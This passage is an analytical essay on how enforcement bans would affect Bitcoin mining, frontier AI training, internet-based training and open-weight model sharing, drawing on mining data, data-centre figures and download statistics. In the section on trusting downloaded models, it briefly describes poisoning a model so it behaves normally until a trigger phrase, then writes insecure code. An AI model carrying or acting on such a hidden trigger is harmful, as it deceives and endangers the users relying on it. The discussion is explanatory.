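Between April and August 2021, the American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Much of this increase came from China's 46% dropping out of the total. That alone would have raised the American share to about 31% and Russia's to 12.6%, even if nobody had moved a machine. Russia therefore gained less than its new share suggests. The United States did add capacity, as its computing power grew from 26.18 EH/s in June to 42.74 EH/s in August.

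Trucks carried machines from China into Kazakhstan, where established miners were swamped with calls from machine owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). The country's power grid couldn't handle the load. After repeated blackouts and a week-long internet shutdown, the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. Kazakhstan's share of global mining had fallen to 13.22% by January 2022, and by 2026 the country was no longer in the top ten.

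Bitcoin mining has partly regrouped. In the third quarter of 2026 the United States had 36.7% of the world's mining, Russia 17.2% and China 12.2%. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is about 0.19 across countries, compared with at least 0.57 when China had three-quarters of the total. The ban replaced one dominant country with a leader that has a smaller share and several rivals. Mining is legal in most of these countries.

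### The covert revival in China

Mining pools, which combine many miners' work, gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance data on where their members connected from. These records showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month, so the Centre thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had been hiding behind foreign internet addresses. By September they seemed content to use Chinese addresses, which avoid the delay of connecting through another country. A slow connection can make a miner lose a reward.

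| Date | China's share of world mining | Computing power in China |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.53% | no figure |
| April 2021 | 46% | about 90 EH/s |
| July–August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 EH/s |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12% | 120 EH/s |
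| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre, and the two marked "about" are calculated from its shares and totals. The later figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. They include data from its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and early 2026 figures reported by ForkLog. Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on machine sales and firmware, so the two series aren't strictly comparable.

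China's share of Bitcoin mining is far below its level before the ban, but Chinese miners now have more computing power than they had when mining was legal. Newer machines do much more computation per unit of electricity, so these miners probably use less electricity than in 2021.

Other estimates for late 2025 are higher. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) cites the data company CryptoQuant, which put China's share at 15% to 20%. Sales of mining machines also point to a revival. The manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Buyers may have sent some of those machines abroad, but sales records don't depend on where a miner's internet connection appears to be.

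Much of the covert mining is in Xinjiang, a remote region with cheap power. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids there that October. Analysts cited by ForkLog linked raids in December to a drop of about 4% in the computing power of China's miners between the first and second quarters of 2026. Philpot links a further decline by the third quarter to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. A campaign in one region can evidently reduce covert mining, but it has not come close to ending it.

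### Why miners join pools

Mining concentrates in two ways, for different reasons. Miners put their machines where power and equipment are cheap. They also join *pools*, which share rewards among members, because they want a steady income.

A miner would need about five modern machines today to have one millionth of the network's computing power. The network produces about 144 blocks a day, or 52,600 a year, so this miner would find one block about every 19 years on average. The chance of finding none in 19 years is about 37%, and the miner would still have to pay for electricity every month.

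A pool sends its members the same block to work on and asks them to report near-misses, guesses that meet a much easier threshold, to show how much work each has done. When any member finds a block, the pool divides the reward in proportion to that work. The five machines would earn about 0.00045 bitcoin a day, minus the pool's fee. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, pools appeared in 2011, when growing competition made mining alone unprofitable. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports that independent miners found only 41 blocks in 2026 through 28 November. That is less than 0.1% of the total.

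Larger mining pools give their members steadier income. A pool with 1% of the computing power finds no block on about one day in four, while a pool with 27% finds about 39 a day. Some pools pay members a fixed rate for their work even when the pool finds fewer blocks than expected, which is easier for a large pool. But the advantage shrinks with size, since a pool that finds dozens of blocks a day already has fairly steady income. This may be why several large pools coexist.

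Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* covers 1,008 blocks, about a week of mining, from around early October 2026. Foundry USA found 26.59% of them, AntPool 21.03% and F2Pool 16.37%, for a combined 64%. Chance can shift a pool's weekly share by a point or two. Over the year to June 2026, the largest pool had 29.3% and the top three had 58.1%, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*.

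AntPool's true share may be larger. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), the bitcoin developer b10c showed that several smaller pools send their members nearly the same blocks as AntPool, and suspected that they were passing on AntPool's work under their own names. In October, AntPool and the pools on b10c's list had a combined share of about 32%, more than Foundry. The list dates from April 2025 and includes Luxor's own pool, so some of these pools may not belong there. AntPool's owner, Bitmain, also makes most of the world's mining machines.

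Pools became more concentrated while mining machines were spreading out. Foundry, an American company, began mining at the end of 2020 and was the largest pool a year later. The top two pools had around 35% of the network's computing power between 2019 and 2022, and more than 55% in December 2023. A pool's nationality is a poor guide to where its members are. Chinese-run pools grew from 42% to 77% of the network between 2015 and 2018, but they accepted miners from all over the world.

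Closing Foundry would probably stop very little mining, because a miner can switch pools by changing an address in the machine's settings. *L* in the earlier model is close to zero, since members would lose at most a few days' earnings. But pools decide which payments go into a block, so pressure on the largest ones could keep certain payments out, at least for a while.

### How authorities find a mining site

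A covert miner has no customers who might inform on him and needs few staff, so he avoids two of the risks that kept Reuter's illegal firms small. But his electricity use gives him away. A modern machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts day and night, and a site with 1,000 of them uses as much power as roughly 3,000 American homes. China's 115 EH/s would need about 575,000 such machines and 2 gigawatts, or more of both if many of the machines are older.

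Grid companies can look for mining in their own records. Mining uses almost the same amount of power all day, while household demand rises and falls. If a miner bypasses the meter, the company sees more electricity entering a local line than its customers are paying for. Nearly all the power becomes heat, so a thermal camera can pick out a warm roof or vent, and the fans that blow the heat out are loud.

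Larger sites are easier to find, so covert miners spread out, while legal miners can build very large facilities. The Cambridge Centre lists small, dispersed operations and off-grid electricity as the main ways Chinese miners hid. A miner who buys electricity directly from a power station does not appear in the grid's customer records, although the station's owner will know, and local officials probably will too.

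The Reuters report *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, republished by LexisNexis, attributes the revival of mining to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. One executive quoted by Blockhead suggested that regional economic interests were making policy more flexible. A province with surplus power gains from miners who buy it around the clock, and its officials can shelter them from Beijing much as Russia sheltered Hydra's operators from German police.

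In some other countries, the state itself mines Bitcoin. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that its computing power rose from 5 to 6 EH/s. The state runs most of this mining on power that the grid can't deliver to customers, while the authorities pursue private miners on household connections. In Iran, which also has state-linked mining, computing power fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy system in February 2026.

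### How far the likeness to AI goes

Miners and AI developers compete for the same power and land. Bitfarms, one of the largest miners, plans to stop mining Bitcoin and convert a site in Washington state for AI or similar computing, according to Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025). Publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI or similar computing. Most mining machines can't do this work because their chips perform only the hashing calculation that mining requires.

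Mining is also easier to spread across sites than frontier AI training. Each guess is independent, so a machine only has to receive a short description of the next block and send back a short answer. An ordinary internet connection is enough, and any machine can stop at any moment without affecting the others. An operator can therefore split 100,000 machines among a hundred sheds in Xinjiang and lose almost no output. The chips in a frontier training run need fast links to one another, so hiding a run this way would be much harder.

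## Training advanced AI models: money, chips and coordination

Unlike bitcoin machines, the chips in a frontier training run have to work together, and a run costs more than most illegal businesses could raise. If governments banned such runs or capped their size, developers could stop, move to a country that ignored the ban, or try to divide the work among many small sites. Their choice would depend on what a run needs and how much of that they could still get.

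### What a frontier run needs

A developer trains a model by feeding it text in batches and slightly correcting its parameters after each batch. Researchers measure the total work in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish these figures, so those for newer models are guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

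AI hardware is usually counted in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at peak. If a training run gets 30% of that speed, doing 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months would take about 560,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. If the hardware used as much power per unit of computing as today's largest sites do, it would draw roughly 480 megawatts, more than half of what the city of San Diego uses on average.

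Very few sites are that large. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Memphis site cost $35.8 billion and had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in August. Its *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million in November.

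The cost of a run is harder to estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. This estimate includes electricity and only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Renting the hardware would cost more. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per H100, renting the 560,000 chips in the example for three months would cost between $1.8 billion and $3.7 billion, though newer chips do the same work for less.

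The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. An older study, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

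Developers pay these bills with money from sales and investors. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The same stock-market filing disclosed a compute bill of $518 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). At the current rate of spending, most of that must be for future years.

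Reuter thought lack of outside credit was possibly the strongest limit on an illegal firm's growth, and it would limit an AI developer far more than a bookmaker. A developer that defied a ban would lose its corporate customers and its access to the stock market just when it needed billions of dollars. Even the $737 million that customers spent on the darknet market Kraken in 2024 would barely have covered one frontier training run, and Kraken's operators kept only a commission. Private frontier training would therefore probably stop where governments enforced a ban, since no criminal business in the earlier cases could have paid for it.

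### Who supplies the chips

The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

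Competition among chip designers does little to ease this bottleneck. Broadcom, which helps Google build its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those chips compete with Nvidia's for both customers and manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is less concentrated, because these companies rent much of their capacity to others. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world total at that time, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%.

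ASML and TSMC are upstream suppliers, as Telegram and Tether are for money launderers, but they are much harder to replace. Xinbi's customers could try another messaging app or stablecoin, while a developer cut off from TSMC would need another factory with comparable machines, which would take years and tens of billions of dollars to build. The Dutch government has used this dependence by refusing to let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

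Control over suppliers affects only chips they have not yet sold. In late 2025, AI chips worldwide already had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the largest single data centre held less than 2% of that total. A ban on training would leave most of those chips in place, running existing models.

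### Why a run favours one site

During training, each chip works on part of the problem and needs the others' results before it can continue. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips have to update one another several times a second. Data centres connect them with special links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits at best, about a thousand times less, and messages take far longer to arrive.

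Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on home computers in the ordinary way would take more than 5,000 years. After each batch, a computer would have to send its corrections and receive the combined result, which means two transfers of 671 billion 32-bit numbers. That takes about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, and the model needed about 235,000 such updates.

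Ordinary training is also fragile. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that one failed chip can halt all the others, and that Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, on 16,384 H100s, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can cope because it owns all the machines, keeps spares nearby and restarts from the last saved copy. If the machines belonged to scattered owners who could leave at any time, interruptions would be normal.

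Large companies can spread a training run over several of their own sites by laying fibre-optic cable between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would reduce the electricity needed in any one place. The run would still have one owner and need a dozen very large buildings. The paper predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

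The need for more computing power is also moving legal training to bigger sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Different companies have owned the largest site in that time, so no owner has a lasting lead, but each new largest site is a more conspicuous target than the one before.

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If a ban closed existing sites and developers had to build new ones elsewhere, regrouping would take far longer than the six months bitcoin mining needed, even if they had the money and chips. Renting existing data centres in a country outside the ban would be quicker.

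### Training over the internet

Several projects try to train models without large sites, and most rely on synchronising less often. Each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps, then shares a summary of what has changed. The group averages these summaries into a new shared version. Participants can send even less data by rounding the numbers and including only the largest changes.

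Both shortcuts reduce quality somewhat. Epoch AI reports that quality fell only a little when participants trained alone for up to 500 steps, but fell more as the number of participants grew. Going from one participant to eight reduced quality as much as cutting computing power by a third. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing power of a single site to get the same result.

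Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model that a project of this kind has finished training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that anyone with the hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold, and repeated the cycle until the model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Slow connections left the chips idle only about 5% of the time.

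The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though it did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

The table compares it with other runs. For most of them, the computing power is an estimate based on a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

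| Model | How developers trained it | Parameters | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | over the internet, invited participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | over the internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | over the internet, mostly home computers | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 19,000 |
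| Orion-100B (2026) | over the internet, a two-day test | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Marin 535B (2026) | one conventional cluster | 535 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 190 |

Parameter counts can be misleading. Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B, but Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it processed only 1.1 billion tokens before its developers stopped training to save money. It was trained on 48 chips in five American data centres. 0G advertises a system for training 107 billion parameters, but calls that system a framework and Covenant-72B a model.

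Marin 535B is the more telling comparison. It is a non-profit project that publishes its work as it goes and uses chips paid for by a foundation gift, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the plan was to use 792 Nvidia chips in eleven racks for about three months. Those chips, in a single room, would do more than five times the computation of the largest training run over the internet, but less than a hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

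Projects that train AI models over the internet were gaining on the frontier until recently. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that these projects' largest training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the projects would close the remaining gap, about a thousandfold, in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trend would last, because the projects would need enormous amounts of hardware, and it did not expect them to catch up this decade.

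The results from 2026 support that doubt. At 20-fold growth, a training run over the internet of about 10²⁵ FLOP should have appeared by the end of the year. Covenant-72B reached a twentieth of that, no more than the largest runs of 2025, and later projects were smaller. If the forum estimate for Mythos 5 is right, the gap has widened to about 2,700-fold. One year without growth could be a pause, since a single well-funded project would be enough to restart it.

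Epoch AI also estimated how large such networks could grow. At its peak, folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which matches the computation used to train frontier models of the GPT-4 generation. The world's bitcoin-mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt. But the bitcoin software automatically pays whoever finds each block, while an AI network has to find buyers for a model that may turn out badly.

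### Checking strangers' contributions

An open project also has to guard against participants who send faulty or malicious corrections, or who claim a reward without doing the work. Covenant-72B paid contributors through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, so cheating could be profitable. In each round, a program called a validator tested submissions by measuring the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's corrections. Corrections that reduced the error received a better score.

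A participant could pass that test by copying someone else's work, so the validator also checked whether each participant's changes helped most on the text they had been told to train on, as honest changes should. If the changes helped more on other text, the score was negative. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted work, and the validator accepted work from about 17 of them.

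Another project, Orion-100B, shows why such checks matter. Its developer, Macrocosmos, opened an earlier version of the underlying system to the public in June 2025, and it "fell over almost immediately", in Cruz's words, partly because of attacks. The company then spent most of a year on small controlled experiments and ran Orion-100B without open participation.

Training a model with strangers tends to require a central party to check their work. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage run by Cloudflare and relied on the validator to choose among them. Pluralis-8B was split among 330 contributors' machines so that nobody held all of it, but Avraham and colleagues describe a single "Authorizer" that admitted every participant and checked their software. BitTorrent users likewise stored files across many machines but kept returning to a few index sites.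 A government that objected to the training could identify the operators of these services and their suppliers, although they would be much cheaper to replace than a data centre.

In *Teutonic-I*, a later contest on the same network as Covenant-72B, contestants each tried to improve the current best model, so there was no need to average strangers' work. A challenger replaced the leader only after a statistical test showed that the challenger predicted text better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 such duels and 203 changes of leader in 70 days. Judging finished models is simpler than judging thousands of partial updates, but the contest produced a model with only 10 billion parameters.

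### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

The best argument against any lasting pull towards large sites is that matching a past frontier model gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better techniques and data make a model of given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, the two trends cut the cost about 4.5-fold a year.

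Starting from $500 million, the cost would fall to about $112 million after one year, $25 million after two, $5.6 million after three and $1.25 million after four, then reach $1 million a few weeks later. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting cost and on which trends continue. The larger starting cost is about what OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024.

| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $500 million to $1 million | Years from $5 billion to $1 million |
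|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and chips | 4.5-fold | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Training methods only | 3-fold | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 15.6 | 21.4 |

A ban might push the answer towards the lower rows. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which use most of their research computing, so a ban that reached those experiments would slow progress. Chip makers would also have less reason to invest if their largest customers stopped buying. But researchers could still refine methods on small models, and followers learn from leaders' publications and products. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train its own.

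The $1 million would cover only the final training run, so a developer would also need skilled staff and money for failed attempts. Even so, thousands of companies and universities could afford such a project, and a government could no longer stop such projects by watching a handful of sites. Epoch AI's better-known estimate, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, describes the price of using models, which falls faster than the cost of training them.

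The cost of staying at the frontier, by contrast, is growing 3.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the cost of a new frontier run would rise from $500 million to about $75 billion in the four years it takes the cost of an existing $500 million run to fall to $1 million. The pull towards a few large sites is therefore strong for the newest models and weakens as each generation ages.

Improving methods would weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If governments forbade runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer who stayed just under the cap could, after four years, train a model that would take about 80 times as much computing today. To hold abilities constant, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, which would bring more and more developers under the rules. Even a fixed cap would catch more developers as the industry grows.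 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the closest thing to a test of an illegal supply chain for AI. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade have little information about it.

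Court cases give firmer figures for individual networks. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 to 6,400 chips, or roughly 4% of the think tank's middle estimate for a year. If that estimate is roughly right, this network was either one of many or small compared with others that prosecutors had not yet charged. The evidence is too limited to say whether a few intermediaries handle most of the trade.

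Smuggling can be dispersed because chips, like drugs, are small and valuable, but the chips have to be brought back together for a large training run. Even if all 140,000 smuggled chips in the middle estimate ended up at one site, they would provide only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power in August 2026. Buyers who use smuggled chips to run existing models don't need to gather them in this way.

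### Tracking large clusters

Many proposals for enforcing limits on AI rely on this need for concentration. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains the reasoning: large data centres are easy to detect and belong to a few companies, so they give governments something to regulate. Epoch AI's ranking shows that outsiders can already find and measure the largest sites without their owners' help. Some researchers also want to monitor the chips themselves. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account.

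A data centre can train a new model, serve customers with an old one, or do both at once, and it looks the same from outside. Inspectors who found a site would still need access to it, or some record of the work, to know what its chips were doing. Ordinary cloud customers would be wary of such inspections because the records could expose their own business.

Rules that rely on large data centres also miss smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find and may add up to a large total capacity. It also concludes that such rules will miss models that small, scattered groups can train together over the internet. For now those models are limited, as the largest finished internet run used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4. The falling cost of training will do more to improve them than any growth in the projects themselves.

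Supporters of tracking can reply that they mainly want to stop new frontier models, which still need sites too large to hide. This is convincing within countries that enforce the ban, but much less so where a government wants the training to continue. A state can fund a data centre without investors, supply it with power and guard it. Other countries may be unable to close it even if they know exactly where it is.

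Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what a state outside a ban could start with. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts it at 170 megawatts, $6.4 billion and the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which is about 7% of Colossus 2's August figure. At 30% of its peak, the whole site would need about eight months to match Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 21 months for a run on the scale suggested for Mythos 5. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. Within that time, Horinger could just about repeat a frontier run of 2025 but not one of 2026.

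The site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, so cutting off Nvidia would not stop it. The remaining leverage is over the machines and memory needed to make such chips in large numbers. German police were able to close Hydra because its servers were outside Russia. Foreign police can't do the same to data centres that a state keeps at home, and the size of the training runs it can shelter will depend on how many good chips it can buy or make.

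## Copying and sharing released AI models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, its developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Hydra's customers needed the site to be online for every purchase, but someone who uses an open-weight model has to find the files only once. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models, points out that a large organisation may download a model once and then never rely on the public version again.

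The strongest models do need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which cost about $1 million at the smuggled-chip prices given earlier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that running such a model at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. Many companies and universities can afford that, and others can rent access. Artificial Analysis lists more than 20 hosting offers for another large model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

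Most downloads are of much smaller models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*), which is small enough to fit on a phone.

### Hugging Face and the most popular models

People still have to find the files, and most of them look in a library of about two million models run by the American company Hugging Face. Like BitTorrent's index sites, it is a central catalogue for files that end up on many separate machines. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for Hugging Face, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

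Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads of released AI models. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, led thousands of volunteers to publish their own versions, and downloads became much less concentrated. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese companies' models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family, accounted for 14% of downloads.

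The largest uploader in the year to August 2025 was lmstudio-community, with a 16.4% share. It repackages other developers' models to run well on ordinary computers, often by rounding the parameters to save memory, and doesn't train its own. The shares of the ten largest uploaders give a Herfindahl index of about 0.05, close to the figure for ransomware groups in late 2026.

Concentration looks much higher if each download is credited to the company that made the original model. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American ones.

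| What is counted | Period | Leader | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of model, by uploader | August 2024 to August 2025 | lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| Downloads of leading language models, by maker | November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| New models built on an existing one | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% |
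| Open-weight choices in research papers that used one model family | 2026 | Qwen | 50% |

Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests, which fetch small models most often. That inflates Qwen's lead because its small models are its most popular. The research papers in the last row are a useful check because their authors chose a model deliberately. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22% of the papers that used a single model family, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS in 0.7%.

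The latest download figures come from a Hugging Face report cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The report puts Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion in six months. That is about 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for February. Qwen's downloads may have grown that fast, or the two counts may include different models.

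The leading developer of base models has changed quickly without any crackdown. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of new derivatives (models made by training an existing one further) in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen took the lead. Developers gain from using the same base as everyone else because tools, guides and add-ons for a popular model often don't work with others. They also lose almost nothing by switching, since the old model keeps working. In the earlier mathematical model, *b* is substantial and *L* is close to zero.

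### Trusting a downloaded model

A downloaded model may not match its description. Someone could publish a weak model under a famous name, or *poison* a model by training it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Inspecting the parameters is unlikely to reveal this, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how a model will respond to every possible input. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is the one the publisher posted, but the publisher may have mislabeled or poisoned it.

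Documentation is becoming less helpful. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Labels are also easy to abuse. Lambert and Brand attribute a spike in derivative models in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filters.

Users who can't check a model have good reason to rely on a known publisher, much as the investors Akerlof described relied on established managing agencies. Three repackagers, including lmstudio-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Their popularity may come from convenience as well as trust, because their files are ready to run. If one of them published a poisoned model by mistake, the model could reach a very large number of people. Hugging Face could suspend all three accounts, but the repackagers could publish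 elsewhere under the same names, and files already downloaded would keep working.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves its answers, often with the reasoning behind them, then trains the student to produce the same answers. Worked solutions teach a skill more efficiently than ordinary web text, so the student needs far less training than a model that starts from scratch. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can also see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which gives the student more information than the chosen word alone.

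One of the most popular distilled models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on answers from its own, much larger R1, so the distilled model depended on both. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1.

Distillation therefore spreads abilities widely but leaves followers dependent on a few leaders. A student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, on the kinds of questions the student's developer thought to ask. If the leading models stopped improving, followers could catch up but would gain little more from copying. They could go further by training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, but that takes more computing power. Longpre and colleagues found that distillation had not become more common among popular models by 2025, although other training methods that often use a larger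 teacher had.

The owner of a closed model can block customers who seem to be collecting its answers to train another model, though it may notice only after they have millions of them, as in Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax. Nobody can block access to an open-weight model after its release, so each strong one released gives every later developer a permanent source of training data.

### If the Chinese companies stopped publishing

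The best open-weight models of late 2026 all come from China. The twelve entries in Artificial Analysis's ranking of large models belong to nine companies, including Moonshot AI, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with a score of 341, and the other eleven score between 318 and 327. If one company stopped publishing, users could switch to another model of almost the same quality, but the Chinese government has authority over all nine companies.

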